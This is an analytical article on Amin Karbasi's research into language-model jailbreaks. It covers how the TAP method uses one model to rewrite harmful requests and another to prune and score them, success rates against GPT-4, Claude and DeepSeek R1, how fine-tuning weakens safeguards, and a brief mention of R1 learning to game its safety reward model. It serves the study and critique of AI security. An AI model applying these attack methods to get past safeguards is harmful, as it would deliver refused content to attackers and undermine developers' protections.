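# Amin Karbasi on how easily language model guardrails are bypassed

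## December 2023: the TAP paper and what it measured

Amin Karbasi is a computer scientist who works on machine learning and the security of AI systems. According to *Amin Karbasi*, the biography on his personal website, he is vice president and chief AI scientist at Cisco, the networking company, where he leads the research group Cisco Foundation AI. He is also an adjunct professor at Stanford. Earlier he was a research scientist at Google, a professor at Yale, and chief scientist at Robust Intelligence, an AI security company that Cisco bought in 2024. An older Cisco author biography, also titled *Amin Karbasi*, lists him as a senior director on leave from Yale. He continues to publish with the Cisco group. *Sec-ACE* (Yang and Karbasi, 2026), released on 2 December 2026, presents 1,294 tasks for testing how well AI agents do security work.

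In December 2023 Karbasi and six co-authors described Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), an automated way to get leading language models to answer requests that their developers had trained them to refuse. They presented a fuller version, *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues), in 2024 at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. Karbasi is the last of the seven listed authors. Six of them, including him, gave Robust Intelligence as an affiliation, so most of the team worked for a company with a commercial interest in AI security.

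### The terms

A language model, or LLM, learns from large amounts of text to write answers to requests. Some requests are harmful, so developers add safety training, which teaches the model to refuse them. This takes a lot of human work. For GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in early 2023, experts from a range of fields wrote requests by hand to expose the model's failures, and OpenAI used human feedback to make them rarer.

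A guardrail is anything meant to stop a model from giving harmful output, such as safety training or a filter that checks the model's inputs or outputs. A jailbreak is an input that gets past these guardrails, so that the model gives an answer its developer meant it to refuse. Mehrotra and colleagues count an attempt as failed if the model replies with harmless information on a related subject.

A black-box attack needs only the ability to send requests and read answers, which any customer has, while a white-box attack needs the model's weights, the internal numbers that training produces. Companies such as OpenAI keep their models' weights secret, but a successful black-box attack shows that this secrecy does not protect the model.

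The attack success rate is the share of tested harmful requests for which the attacker found a jailbreak. An attacker may make many attempts at each request, so the rate can be 90% even when the model refuses nearly every attempt.

### How the team tested TAP

TAP uses two language models to attack a third. One rewrites a harmful request in several ways. The other discards rewrites that stray from the original request, scores the target's answers to the rest, and keeps the most promising attempts for another round. TAP needs no access to the target's internals and no human supervision. It produces readable text, which is harder for a filter to detect than the gibberish strings some earlier attacks produced.

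The closest earlier method was PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), which Patrick Chao and colleagues published in 2023. PAIR also has one model rewrite requests for another, but it follows a single line of attempts at a time and does no screening. To find out what TAP's two additions contributed, Mehrotra and colleagues removed them one at a time and attacked GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's newest model when they ran the first tests. The full method succeeded on 42 of 50 requests. It succeeded on 24 without the several rewrites at each step and on 36 without the screening. Removing the screening also raised the average number of queries (messages sent to the target) from 22.5 to 55.4 per request.

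The 50 requests came from a set the PAIR team had put together, covering 32 categories of harm. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 10, and only a 10, meaning a complete answer to the harmful request, counted as a jailbreak. The TAP team then checked the answers themselves, following labelling guidelines from an earlier jailbreak study and without knowing which method had produced each answer.

They also built a second set of 123 requests, but only after finishing their experiments on the first, so that it could not influence the design of TAP. This guards against the possibility that TAP just happens to suit the first 50 requests. It does less to show that TAP works on other kinds of harm, because the team had a language model write the new requests as variants of the old ones.

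### What they found

The table gives the NeurIPS results as counts out of 50, which are easier to weigh than percentages: one request is worth two points.

| Target model | In the December 2023 version? | Average queries per request | Jailbreaks, GPT-4 as judge | Jailbreaks, human check | Jailbreaks with Llama-Guard added, GPT-4 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | Yes | 11.8 | 49 | 42 | 50 |
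| Llama-2-7B | Yes | 66.4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Yes | 23.1 | 38 | 40 | 42 |
| GPT-4 | Yes | 28.8 | 45 | 37 | 42 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Yes | 22.5 | 42 | 38 | 40 |
| PaLM 2 | Yes | 16.2 | 49 | 35 | 39 |
| Gemini Pro | No | 12.4 | 48 | 38 | 45 |
| GPT-4o | No | 16.2 | 47 | 44 | 48 |
| Claude 3 Opus | No | 116.2 | 30 | 21 | 22 |

Against GPT-4, TAP found jailbreaks for 90% of the requests (45 of 50), using 28.8 queries on average. PAIR found them for 60% (30 of 50), using 39.6. (The paper's introduction gives PAIR's average as 37.7, but the results table lists that figure for GPT-3.5 Turbo.) Against GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, TAP reached 94% and PAIR 78%. Running TAP with GPT-4 as the scoring model cost less than three dollars per harmful request on each of the main commercial targets.

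The average query counts include the requests on which TAP failed, so the GPT-4 run took about 1,440 queries and produced 45 jailbreaks, or one for every 32 queries. TAP succeeded about once every 17 queries against GPT-4o. Against Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's strongest model in early 2024, it succeeded about once every 194 queries and failed on 20 of the 50 requests. GPT-4 resisted the great majority of individual attempts, but this protected it very little because the attacker was a program that could keep trying at almost no cost.

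Unlike the other models, Llama-2-7B, a small model whose weights Meta made public, resisted TAP, which succeeded on only 2 of 50 requests (4%). But a white-box attack called GCG had succeeded against the same model on 27 of 50 requests (54%), using about 256,000 queries for each, so the model's resistance to TAP does not prove that safety training works against other kinds of attack.

Mehrotra and colleagues also took jailbreaks that had worked on one model and tried them unchanged on others. Of the 45 that had worked on GPT-4, 31 worked on GPT-4o, 28 on Google's Gemini Pro, 12 on Google's PaLM 2, 5 on Claude 3 Opus and none on Llama-2-7B.

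The results were similar on the second set of requests. TAP's success rate was 89% against GPT-4, 85% against GPT-4 Turbo and 6% against Llama-2-7B. The team lacked the resources to run this set on GPT-4o or Claude 3 Opus, so the figures for those two models come only from the 50 requests.

### With a filter added

All of these figures are for models with their own safety training and no extra filter. The team also tested models protected by Llama-Guard, a small language model that Meta had tuned to classify requests and answers as safe or unsafe. When Llama-Guard classified an answer as unsafe, the user got a standard refusal instead. For GPT-4 or Claude, Llama-Guard is a third-party guardrail, meaning a filter made by someone other than the model's developer.

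It helped only a little. TAP's success rate fell from 90% to 84% against GPT-4, from 60% to 44% against Claude 3 Opus and from 4% to zero against Llama-2-7B. Across all nine models, jailbreaks fell from 350 to 328 out of a possible 450. Against GPT-4o, the success rate did not fall, but the average number of queries rose from 16.2 to 50.

Small differences in these columns mean little. With the filter on, TAP's count of jailbreaks against GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from 38 to 42, and PAIR's count against Claude 3 Opus doubled from 12 to 24. A filter that only withholds answers is unlikely to make a model easier to break, so results probably vary a good deal from one run to the next, and GPT-4's fall from 45 to 42 could be chance too. The experiment does show that one small filter, Llama-Guard as it stood in 2024, left most of the targets open to attack. Larger or better filters might have done more.

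### How far to trust the numbers

Mehrotra and colleagues state several limits, the most important of which concerns the judge. When they compared GPT-4's verdicts with their own, they found a false negative rate of zero but a false positive rate of 13%, meaning GPT-4 sometimes counted a jailbreak where there was none. These errors matter more in TAP because GPT-4 also scores answers during the search, which ends at the first answer it accepts. Over dozens of attempts, there are many chances for a wrong verdict to end the search early and be counted as a success.

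In a side experiment, the team gave the scoring job to GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model. The success rate against GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84% to 4% because GPT-3.5 Turbo repeatedly marked attempts as successful too soon.

For this reason the human check is the better guide, and it gives lower figures: 74% for GPT-4, 88% for GPT-4o and 42% for Claude 3 Opus. Across the nine models, the team counted 297 jailbreaks, about 15% fewer than the 350 GPT-4 had counted. TAP still leads PAIR under the human check, although its lead against GPT-4 shrinks from 15 requests to 7. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the humans counted two more jailbreaks than GPT-4 did, which is hard to reconcile with a false negative rate of zero. Mehrotra and colleagues checked the results of their own method, and they grant that other guidelines could have produced other counts.

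The sample of 50 requests is also small. With 45 successes, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate against GPT-4 runs from about 79% to 96%. This is enough to show that GPT-4 was easy to jailbreak with this method, but the range is too wide to rank it against GPT-4 Turbo or GPT-4o.

The requests were for harmful information or misinformation, and the team left biased answers and the leaking of personal data to future work. They cut each answer off at 150 tokens, roughly a hundred words, so GPT-4 and the human checkers judged only the opening of a longer reply. Neither assessed whether the answer would have helped a person do something they could not have done with a search engine, so the success rates show how often a model broke its developer's rules, not how much danger followed.

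The team reported the findings to the organisations concerned when the paper was published. They released their code but only a few working jailbreaks, arguing that open research on such weaknesses draws attention and money to fixing them.

The results also come from two periods. The December 2023 version covered six models and the first set of requests, and it suggested that others test a filter on the model's answers. Gemini Pro, the second set of requests and the Llama-Guard runs were added later, as were GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, which did not exist in 2023. The figures for the original six did not change between versions. Companies revise the models behind their services without notice, and Mehrotra and colleagues could not tell how much such revisions had affected their results. They suspected that revisions and chance explained why PAIR scored differently in their tests than in its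 designers' tests. Newer models have since replaced all nine, so the table records how well models resisted one attack in 2023 and the first half of 2024.

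## 2023 and 2024: the argument that safeguards are weak, and the advice to companies

Karbasi discussed TAP with Yaron Singer, who was chief executive of Robust Intelligence and a co-author of the paper, in the first interview of the company's *AI Security Interview Series*. Only an undated summary of the recorded interview is available. It describes Karbasi as an associate professor at Yale and gives the topic as automated jailbreaking of black-box models. It quotes neither of them, so it does not show what Karbasi thinks about safeguards. This account does not draw on Wired's December 2023 article about TAP.

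Other press coverage adds nothing in Karbasi's own words. Dark Reading's *Researchers Use AI to Jailbreak ChatGPT, Other LLMs* (2023) and Help Net Security's *Researchers automated jailbreaking of LLMs with other LLMs* both quote the TAP paper and a post on the company's website. Dark Reading attributes a line about guardrails failing to protect businesses to the researchers' "report", but it comes from the company's post. Cisco later republished that post as *Using AI to Automatically Jailbreak GPT-4 and Other LLMs* and named Paul Kassianik, one of Karbasi's co-authors on the paper, as its writer. The paper is therefore the best guide to Karbasi's views in this period, because he co-signed it, while the stronger claims in the post are the company's.

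### The argument in the paper

Most earlier jailbreaks either took a person a lot of trial and error or worked only on models whose inner workings were public. Mehrotra and colleagues argue that automatic attacks are a greater risk because people who know nothing about language models can use them, and because the attacks are easier to scale up to larger models.

The argument then turns to access: a black-box attack works through the same service that customers use, so secrecy does not stop it. (The December 2023 text has a misprint here. It reads "does prevent attacks" where the argument needs "does not".)

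The experiments support the steps on automation and access, since TAP ran without human help and bypassed the guardrails of models whose weights the team had never seen. The remaining step, that TAP's readable requests are harder to detect than gibberish, has less support. It relies on earlier work about meaningless strings rather than on a test of whether a filter could spot TAP's own requests.

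Together the steps support the conclusion that a business should not rely on a model's safety training to stop a persistent attacker. They don't show why the training fails. It may change only the surface of a model's behaviour, or it may change the behaviour thoroughly but leave gaps that a program making dozens of attempts will eventually find. The success rates could look the same in both cases. Other researchers claim that safety training is shallow, meaning that it acts mainly on the first few words of an answer. Princeton University's *Why it’s so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots* describes their work.

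Mehrotra and colleagues offer an explanation for why one model, Llama-2-7B, resisted attack when the others did not. When they tried hand-written requests on it, it refused every request for harmful information and put refusing ahead of following its other instructions. This suggests that a model's resistance depends partly on whether it prioritizes obeying the user or refusing harm when the two conflict. But a model that refuses too readily is less useful. The main open question, according to Mehrotra and colleagues, is whether developers can protect a model against readable attacks without making its answers to harmless requests worse.

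### What the company claimed

In *Using AI to Automatically Jailbreak GPT-4 and Other LLMs*, posted on 5 December 2023, Robust Intelligence went further than the paper. It wrote that the findings "suggest that this vulnerability is universal across LLM technology" and that it saw no obvious patch that would fundamentally fix the vulnerability.

The word "universal" fits the results badly, because TAP had almost entirely failed against Llama-2-7B, one of the six models in the December version of the paper. The word is easier to defend if it means that every model is vulnerable to some attack, since the white-box attack GCG had broken Llama-2-7B on about half of the requests. But six models are too few to establish that general claim about jailbreaks.

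Elsewhere in the post, Robust Intelligence wrote that TAP could make models "like GPT-4 and Llama-2" produce hundreds of harmful responses "in mere minutes". But against the only Llama-2 model in the paper, TAP found two jailbreaks in about 3,300 queries. The paper also reports efficiency in queries to the target, not in minutes.

The post describes using few queries as a form of stealth, because a burst of requests can alert whoever runs the model. It says TAP cut the average number of queries by 30%, from about 38 to about 29, but those figures give a cut of 24%, or 27% using the figure for PAIR in the paper's results table.

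Another claim, that "more capable LLMs are easier to break", appears in both the post and the paper, so Karbasi did put his name to it. The evidence is thin. Mehrotra and colleagues cite TAP's success rates, which were 4% against Llama-2-7B and 76% to 98% against the GPT models and PaLM 2. But TAP also succeeded on 98% of requests against Vicuna-13B, the small model it used to write its attacks. Among OpenAI's models, the order depends on who judged the responses. TAP did better against GPT-4 than against the older GPT-3.5 Turbo when GPT-4 was the judge, but slightly worse when the team checked the responses themselves. The team also notes that many benchmarks suggest GPT-4 is harder to jailbreak than Vicuna-13B. They attribute Llama-2-7B's resistance to how it handles conflicting aims, and a developer could presumably train a very capable model to handle them the same way.

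The claim that small models without safety training can jailbreak large ones is better supported, though TAP also needed a strong model to judge the answers. Vicuna-13B wrote the attacks, but TAP's performance fell sharply when GPT-3.5 Turbo was the judge. The team suggests that a small model tuned for judging might work as well, but leaves this as an open problem.

There may indeed have been no obvious patch in 2023, since even Llama-2-7B was open to GCG.

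### The fine-tuning study

In May 2024 the company published a study that more directly addresses why safeguards fail. It concerned fine-tuning, in which a business trains an existing model further on its own material, for instance to improve the model's knowledge of medicine or law. Karbasi is not the listed author. Cisco, which now hosts the write-up, credits Blaine Nelson, another co-author of the TAP paper. The press release, Robust Intelligence's *Fine-Tuning Breaks Model Alignment and Introduces New Vulnerabilities* (2024), quotes Singer.

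Nelson's team started from Llama-2-7B because their earlier jailbreaking research had found it well protected. They compared it with three variants that Microsoft researchers had fine-tuned for biomedicine, finance and law, none of which was meant to be harmful. The biomedical one, for example, was trained on abstracts of medical papers.

The team then gave each model 250 jailbreak requests from an existing test set. They had first removed harmless requests and those written in a form the models could not understand well enough to answer. People scored each response from 0 to 4 on whether the model understood the request, whether it complied and whether the response was harmful.

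The original model averaged 0.54 for compliance and the variants between 1.66 and 1.73, hence the company's figure of "more than 3 times". For harmfulness, the original averaged 0.10 and the variants between 1.05 and 1.10. The variants understood the requests slightly less well than the original did, so better comprehension cannot explain the difference.

The most widely repeated figure was the 22-fold increase in harmful output. The original model gave harmful responses (those scoring above 1 for harmfulness) to 4 of 250 requests, or 1.6%, while the variants did so for 66, 67 and 69, or 26.4% to 27.6%. The odds of a harmful response (harmful responses divided by harmless ones) were a little over 22 times higher for the variants, as Cisco correctly reports in the findings of its write-up. But the write-up's introduction and the press release both misstate this as "22 times more likely". The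 variants were about 17 times more likely to give a harmful response.

Either multiple is fragile because it depends on just four responses from the original model. If there had been eight, the increase would have been about eightfold. But the gap is far too large to be due to chance. The threshold was low, at anything above 1 on a scale that ran to 4, and nearly three quarters of the variants' responses still did not meet it, so fine-tuning had badly weakened the safeguards but not removed them.

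The press release described the danger as "still unknown to many AI organizations", but researchers outside the company had already reported it. In January 2024, Stanford HAI's policy brief *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* warned that even harmless training data could weaken a model's safeguards. Drawing on *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), the brief also reported that fine-tuning on just ten harmful examples had made GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat answer most harmful requests.

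Nelson's team say they don't fully understand the cause, but they offer a hypothesis. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step some continuations are more probable than others. An answer is one path among a vast number of possible ones. On their account, safety training makes the paths that lead to harmful answers less probable without removing them, and steers the model towards other responses, such as a refusal. Fine-tuning then adjusts the model's weights to favour new material, and even a small adjustment may undo the earlier steering.

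The results fit this account. Medical abstracts and financial news are unlikely to have taught the variants how to answer most of the harmful requests, so the material was probably already in the original model. The study is weaker evidence on how the variants lost the steering. The Microsoft researchers had mixed their specialist texts with general instructions, and training on instructions may make a model more obedient. If so, the variants may have complied because of this added obedience, which Llama-2-7B's refusals had restrained. Comparing variants trained with and without the instructions could have separated the effect of the instructions from that of the specialist texts.

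### The advice, and who was selling

Robust Intelligence drew the same lesson from both pieces of work. In December 2023 the company advised businesses to use a "model-agnostic approach" (one that works with any model) to check inputs and outputs in real time. In 2024 it called for continuous testing and a separate safety layer that fine-tuning would not affect.

A good argument for this advice is that a business that rents GPT-4 cannot redo its safety training but can put a filter in front of the model. Fine-tuning the main model also leaves a separate filter's weights unchanged, so the fine-tuning study supports the advice more directly than TAP does.

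If readable attacks are harder to detect, as the TAP paper argues, a filter on inputs will miss some of them. Filtering outputs should be easier, because a successful jailbreak must produce a harmful answer, whatever the request looked like. Yet the paper said of filtering outputs only that "further work is needed to test the viability of this approach", and that it is of limited use when a service shows its answer word by word, as OpenAI's did, because the user may read part of the answer before the whole can be checked. The company's post, published with the paper, mentioned neither reservation. The TAP team later tested a filter, Llama-Guard, which stopped few of the attacks.

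The company also sold what it recommended. Robust Intelligence's *We instill integrity in AI-based decision making* describes its product, the AI Firewall, as software that "wraps around" a model to protect it from mistakes. The December post ended by inviting readers to get in touch about the AI Firewall, and the press release on fine-tuning ended with an offer to demonstrate the company's testing product. Cisco's copy of the December post promotes Cisco's own product, AI Defense, instead. It also refers to the efforts of "the model creators" rather than those of "OpenAI, Google, and Meta", but it keeps the claim that the weakness is universal.

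The December 2023 paper lists Karbasi under Yale and Google Research, and Google made one of the models whose safeguards TAP bypassed. The later version lists him under Robust Intelligence, and he went on to work for Cisco, so he came to share the commercial interest.

That interest is a reason to check the claims. The word "universal", the hundreds of responses from Llama-2, the 30% cut in queries and the "22 times more likely" all overstate the danger. But a problem that a company exaggerates can still be real. The TAP team released their code so others could test the method, and the fine-tuning result matches what researchers outside the company had already found. The advice is harder to check, because neither post reports how well the AI Firewall stood up to TAP, which is what a customer would most want to know.

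### The case for publishing

Mehrotra and colleagues acknowledged that their work could help people get harmful material out of public models with fewer resources. They still thought the benefits of open research justified releasing the findings, and that such research was becoming more pressing as language models spread beyond stand-alone chatbots.

Jailbreaks can also be used defensively, in safety training. OpenAI had relied on experts to supply them, and an automatic method could do so with much less labour. The company's post made a similar point.

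However, the paper's own argument also counts against publishing. The team warned that anyone can use an automatic attack, and then released one. In ordinary software security, a researcher who reports a flaw can usually expect the developer to fix it before attackers exploit it widely. Here the company itself said that it saw no obvious fix, so the team's warning to developers gave less protection than it normally would. But PAIR had been public since October 2023, so attackers already had an automatic method that worked on GPT-4 more than half the time.

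## January 2025: the test of DeepSeek R1

On 31 January 2025 Cisco published *Evaluating Security Risk in DeepSeek and Other Frontier Reasoning Models*. DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up, had just released R1, a reasoning model, which writes out a long series of steps before it answers. R1 rivalled OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and coding, and DeepSeek had reportedly trained it for about $6 million. Anyone could download its weights. Cisco reported that an automated attack got past R1's safeguards on every harmful request the team tried.

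The post names six researchers: Karbasi, Singer and Kassianik from Robust Intelligence, by then part of Cisco, and Mahdi Sabbaghi, Hamed Hassani and George Pappas from the University of Pennsylvania. It quotes none of them, so its wording should be attributed to the group and the company rather than to Karbasi specifically. Four days later the same six released a paper, *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time* (Sabbaghi, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025), on an automated attack that itself uses step-by-step reasoning. The paper repeats the main claims about R1, this time with Karbasi as a listed author.

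### The design

The requests came from *HarmBench*, a public test set. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) built it because researchers had been measuring attacks in incompatible ways. They counted at least nine different set-ups in earlier work, and found that changing the maximum answer length could change an attack success rate by up to 30%.

Of HarmBench's 510 harmful requests, 400 are text only: 200 "standard" requests, 100 for copyrighted material and 100 that come with background documents. Cisco wrote that it drew 50 requests at random from HarmBench, which it described as 400 requests in seven categories. Sabbaghi and colleagues describe their own 50 as a sample of the standard requests. Cisco's 50 probably were too, since the post's summary mentions six categories and the standard set leaves out copyright. Mazeika and colleagues relied on the requests with attached documents or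 images to cover harmful information that a search engine could not easily supply. A sample of standard requests is therefore a poor measure of danger, as the TAP requests were.

The team ran the models at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most probable next token. At higher temperatures it sometimes picks another, so the same request can get different answers. Temperature 0 makes a test easier to repeat, and Cisco called it the most conservative setting, which seems fair. In *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues at Microsoft found that temperature barely changed the average success of a single attempt except at the highest settings. But it did change how much success rates varied across requests, and an attacker who can keep trying gains from any request that the model only sometimes refuses.

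Cisco used software to detect refusals and had people verify the jailbreaks, then reported the attack success rates. The whole assessment cost less than $50, or under a dollar per request, compared with under three dollars for TAP.

### The results and the sampling error

Cisco gave its results for each model in a chart, and some news reports got them wrong. TechRadar's *DeepSeek ‘incredibly vulnerable’ to attacks, research claims* gave 86% to "GPT 1.5 Pro", which does not exist. SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test* reported 100% for R1, 26% for o1 and between 36% and 96% for the other four. The table uses the figures in the February paper because they fit that range. It shows both of the team's figures for o1-preview, the early version of o1 that they tested.

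| Target model | Jailbreaks out of 50 | Attack success rate | 95% interval | TAP's success rate in the February paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 50 | 100% | 93–100% | Not run |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 48 | 96% | 87–99% | 90% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 43 | 86% | 74–93% | 88% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) | 32 | 64% | 50–76% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 18 | 36% | 24–50% | 28% |
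| o1-preview (OpenAI), January post | 13 | 26% | 16–40% | – |
| o1-preview (OpenAI), February paper | 28 | 56% | 42–69% | 20% |

R1 and Llama 3.1 differ by only two requests, which could easily be chance. R1's 50 out of 50 is also compatible with a model that would resist up to 7% of such requests. The seven-request gap between R1 and GPT-4o is probably real, although their intervals just touch. If the two models were equally weak, a gap that large would occur in about one in 80 comparisons. The results for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 are too close to rank the two models. Gemini resisted more requests than all three, and Claude more than Gemini, by margins that chance would not easily explain. The order of Claude and o1-preview is uncertain on the January figures.

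Cisco also broke the results down by category of harm, but 50 requests spread over six categories leaves about eight in each, which is too few to conclude much about any one category.

The second figure for o1-preview is a bigger problem than chance. The attack's success rate rose from 26% in the post to 56% in the paper, and sampling error is unlikely to explain the difference. The team probably changed how it set up the attack, because the variants in the paper succeeded against o1-preview on 6% to 56% of requests. The paper's 100% for R1 comes from the same variant as the 56%. If the post's 100% does too, the headline comparison used the strongest variant on R1 but a weaker one on o1-preview, and the gap with the same variant on both is 44 percentage points rather than 74. Cisco also wrote that o1 "blocks a majority of adversarial attacks", but the strongest variant found jailbreaks for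 most of the requests.

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many comparisons of attack success rates fail in this way. They compare this to a medical trial that measures three-year survival under one treatment and two-year survival under another, which would be unfair no matter how many patients took part. They argue that the estimated quantities must be comparable before sampling error is worth calculating.

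Two more differences may have worsened R1's result. Cisco did not state whether the team used DeepSeek's own service, which has a filter, or ran the downloaded weights, which have none. R1 also shows its reasoning, while o1-preview hides it. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), the company's technical report, gives the unfiltered model a HarmBench safety score of 35% with the reasoning visible and 58% with it hidden. Much of that low score came from requests for copyrighted text, which Cisco's six categories probably excluded, but the 23-point difference shows how much a score can depend on which part of the output a judge reads.

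### Did cheap training cause the weakness?

Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods "may have compromised its safety mechanisms", and Sabbaghi and colleagues repeated this in nearly the same words. Cisco's post lists three methods: reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers; chain-of-thought, in which the model works step by step and checks its own work; and distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one.

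Distillation cannot explain R1's poor result, because DeepSeek used it after R1 was built, to make smaller models from it, as the post explains. The other two methods are hard to blame on this evidence, because o1-preview is also a reasoning model and resisted better than most. Sabbaghi and colleagues note that OpenAI had used reasoning to make the o1 family safer. Low cost also doesn't explain why Llama 3.1 405B, a large conventional model from one of the richest companies in the field, did almost as badly as R1.

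The test compared finished models that differ in data, size, training and safety work, so it could not isolate any one cause. If DeepSeek had simply put little effort into safety, the result would have looked the same. TweakTown's *DeepSeek AI found to be stunningly vulnerable to jailbreaking* quotes DJ Sampath, a Cisco vice president, suggesting that the investment had "perhaps not gone into" safety and security.

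A better comparison is with DeepSeek-V3, a conventional model that DeepSeek built from the same base model as R1. If the reasoning training weakened the guardrails, R1 should be easier to jailbreak than V3. Three groups tested both models in 2025. DeepSeek-AI combined its own unsafe questions with a collection of 2,232 jailbreak templates. Zhou, Liu and colleagues, two of whom worked at Cisco Research, used an existing set of jailbreaks in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025). *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) used the 200 standard HarmBench requests, with jailbreaks that R1 had written.

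| Study | R1, harmful answers under attack | V3, harmful answers under attack | A model from another developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-AI, no added filter | 85.9% | 36.4% | GPT-4o: 30.4% |
| Zhou and colleagues | 73.9% | 84.6% | o3-mini: 56.6% |
| *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* | 72.5% | 66.0% | Llama 3.1 8B: 76.0% |

The studies disagree. DeepSeek's own figures fit Cisco's suggestion best, since R1 did far worse than V3. Zhou and colleagues found the reverse, and in the third study all the models did about equally badly under attack. In that study, R1 was clearly worse only on plain requests without a jailbreak, giving harmful answers to 30% of them, compared with 18% for V3 and 13.5% for Llama 3.1 8B. The three studies used different jailbreaks and different judges, so their percentages cannot be compared across rows, or with Cisco's, which counted a request as broken if any attempt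 succeeded.

Even DeepSeek's figures do not settle the matter, because R1 and V3 may have had different amounts of safety training. DeepSeek trained a scoring model on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe, then used it to reward R1 for safe answers. But it applied rewards of this kind only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of R1's final stage of training, because it found that with more steps R1 could learn to game the scoring. Zhou and colleagues suggest that R1's safety training was insufficient, and *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* attributes the weakness to a lack of extensive safety training.

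Too little safety training is the likelier explanation. It accounts for o1-preview's better result, which a general fault in reasoning models would not. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) also supports it, reporting that extra safety training made the R1 models much safer with no notable loss of reasoning ability. The same study found that distillation had made the smaller R1 models less safe than the models DeepSeek built them from. This gives Cisco's worry about distillation some support for those models, but not for R1. Whatever the cause, DeepSeek did not soon fix the problem, as Pelrine reports success rates of 98% to 100% against its later V4-Pro in *Security Stress Test*.

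### Press coverage and criticism

Most headlines were about DeepSeek alone. The test used 50 harmful requests, and the attack had to find a jailbreak for each. Dyos (2025) mistakenly wrote in Fortune's *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts* that the researchers had tried 50 common jailbreak prompts. Dyos compared R1's result with o1-preview's 26% and left out the models with results in between. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

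Others noted the chart's results for other models. Tangermann, in *DeepSeek Failed Every Single Security Test, Researchers Found*, pointed out that Llama 3.1 had done almost as badly, and quoted the head of Adversa AI, another security company, as saying that every model can be broken with enough effort. CX Today observed that R1 was not much worse than Llama or GPT-4o. Readers made the same point under Cisco's post. One asked how confident the team was about the training methods and suggested that DeepSeek had merely given safety little emphasis. Another asked for a section on limitations, which the post lacks.

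Three days after the post, researchers at FAR.AI, a non-profit that studies AI safety, published *Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2025). They called R1's guardrails "illusory and easily removed", but applied the same description to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic that customers can fine-tune.

### A new message and the same advice

In December 2023 Robust Intelligence called the weakness universal. In January 2025 Cisco wrote that R1 "contrasts starkly with other leading models". Both can be true, since every model may be breakable while some take much more work to break, but Cisco's statement fits its data better than Robust Intelligence's fit its own. If all models are about equally weak, a business gains nothing by switching models, and a separate filter is the obvious remedy. But if they differ as much as Claude and Llama did, it can also protect itself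 by choosing a more resistant model.

Cisco recommended third-party guardrails, as Robust Intelligence had in 2023, and mentioned that its product AI Defense used a similar testing method. The post reported no tests of third-party guardrails, so its results don't show how much one would have helped.

Better evidence for the advice came from DeepSeek. The filter on its service checks conversations for risky keywords and sends the matches to V3 for review. With the filter on, R1's rate of unsafe answers under attack fell from 85.9% to 4.3%, and the system refused 87.3% of the requests. The jailbreaks came from a fixed collection, but a program like TAP can adapt to a filter, so the protection may be weaker against a determined attacker. In a harder test, the February paper's strongest attack succeeded on only one of 50 requests against Cygnet, a model with special safety training and a strict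 filter, but it is unclear how much of the protection came from the filter.

DeepSeek advises anyone who runs R1 to add a similar filter. A company that downloads the weights does not get DeepSeek's own filter, so it must build one or get one from someone else. Cisco's advice was sound for these users, though its explanation of R1's weakness was largely guesswork.

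## 2025 and 2026: how the claims compare with later evidence

Karbasi has no known statements on guardrails from 2026. His posts for Cisco that year, including the one in which he and Yang present Sec-ACE, are about AI systems that do security work. The claims to check therefore date from 2023 to early 2025, when he and his colleagues said that attackers can get past the safeguards of leading models and that businesses need protection from outside the model. A third claim, that safety training is shallow, comes from other researchers, but if true it would help explain the first.

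### Getting past the safeguards

In May 2026 Cisco published a much larger test than the one it had run on R1. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), which Karbasi did not co-write, tested 15 closed models (models whose developers keep the weights secret) from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Conley and Chang sent each model 2,006 single requests designed to get past its safeguards. They also ran 6,986 attacks in conversations, where the attacker could react to a refusal and try again. The table gives the results for nine of the models.

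| Model | Single requests that succeeded | Attacks in conversation that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 4.7% | 23.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on (xAI) | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off (xAI) | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Nova 2 Lite (Amazon) | 34.1% | 7.9% |
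| Nova Lite (Amazon) | 63.6% | 28.9% |
| Nova Micro (Amazon) | 64.9% | 30.9% |

Every model failed some of the time, and most of those that looked safest on single requests did clearly worse in conversation. TAP had shown that GPT-4 was also vulnerable to repeated attempts.

These percentages are not directly comparable with TAP's, though. TAP's success rate is the share of harmful requests for which any attempt worked, while Conley and Chang counted the share of individual attacks that worked. Their attacks came from 1,456 conversations, with about five attacks in each, so the share of conversations in which the attacker eventually succeeded could be higher than the percentages in the table. Each model faced only about 97 conversations, too few to rank models whose attack success rates differ by a few points.

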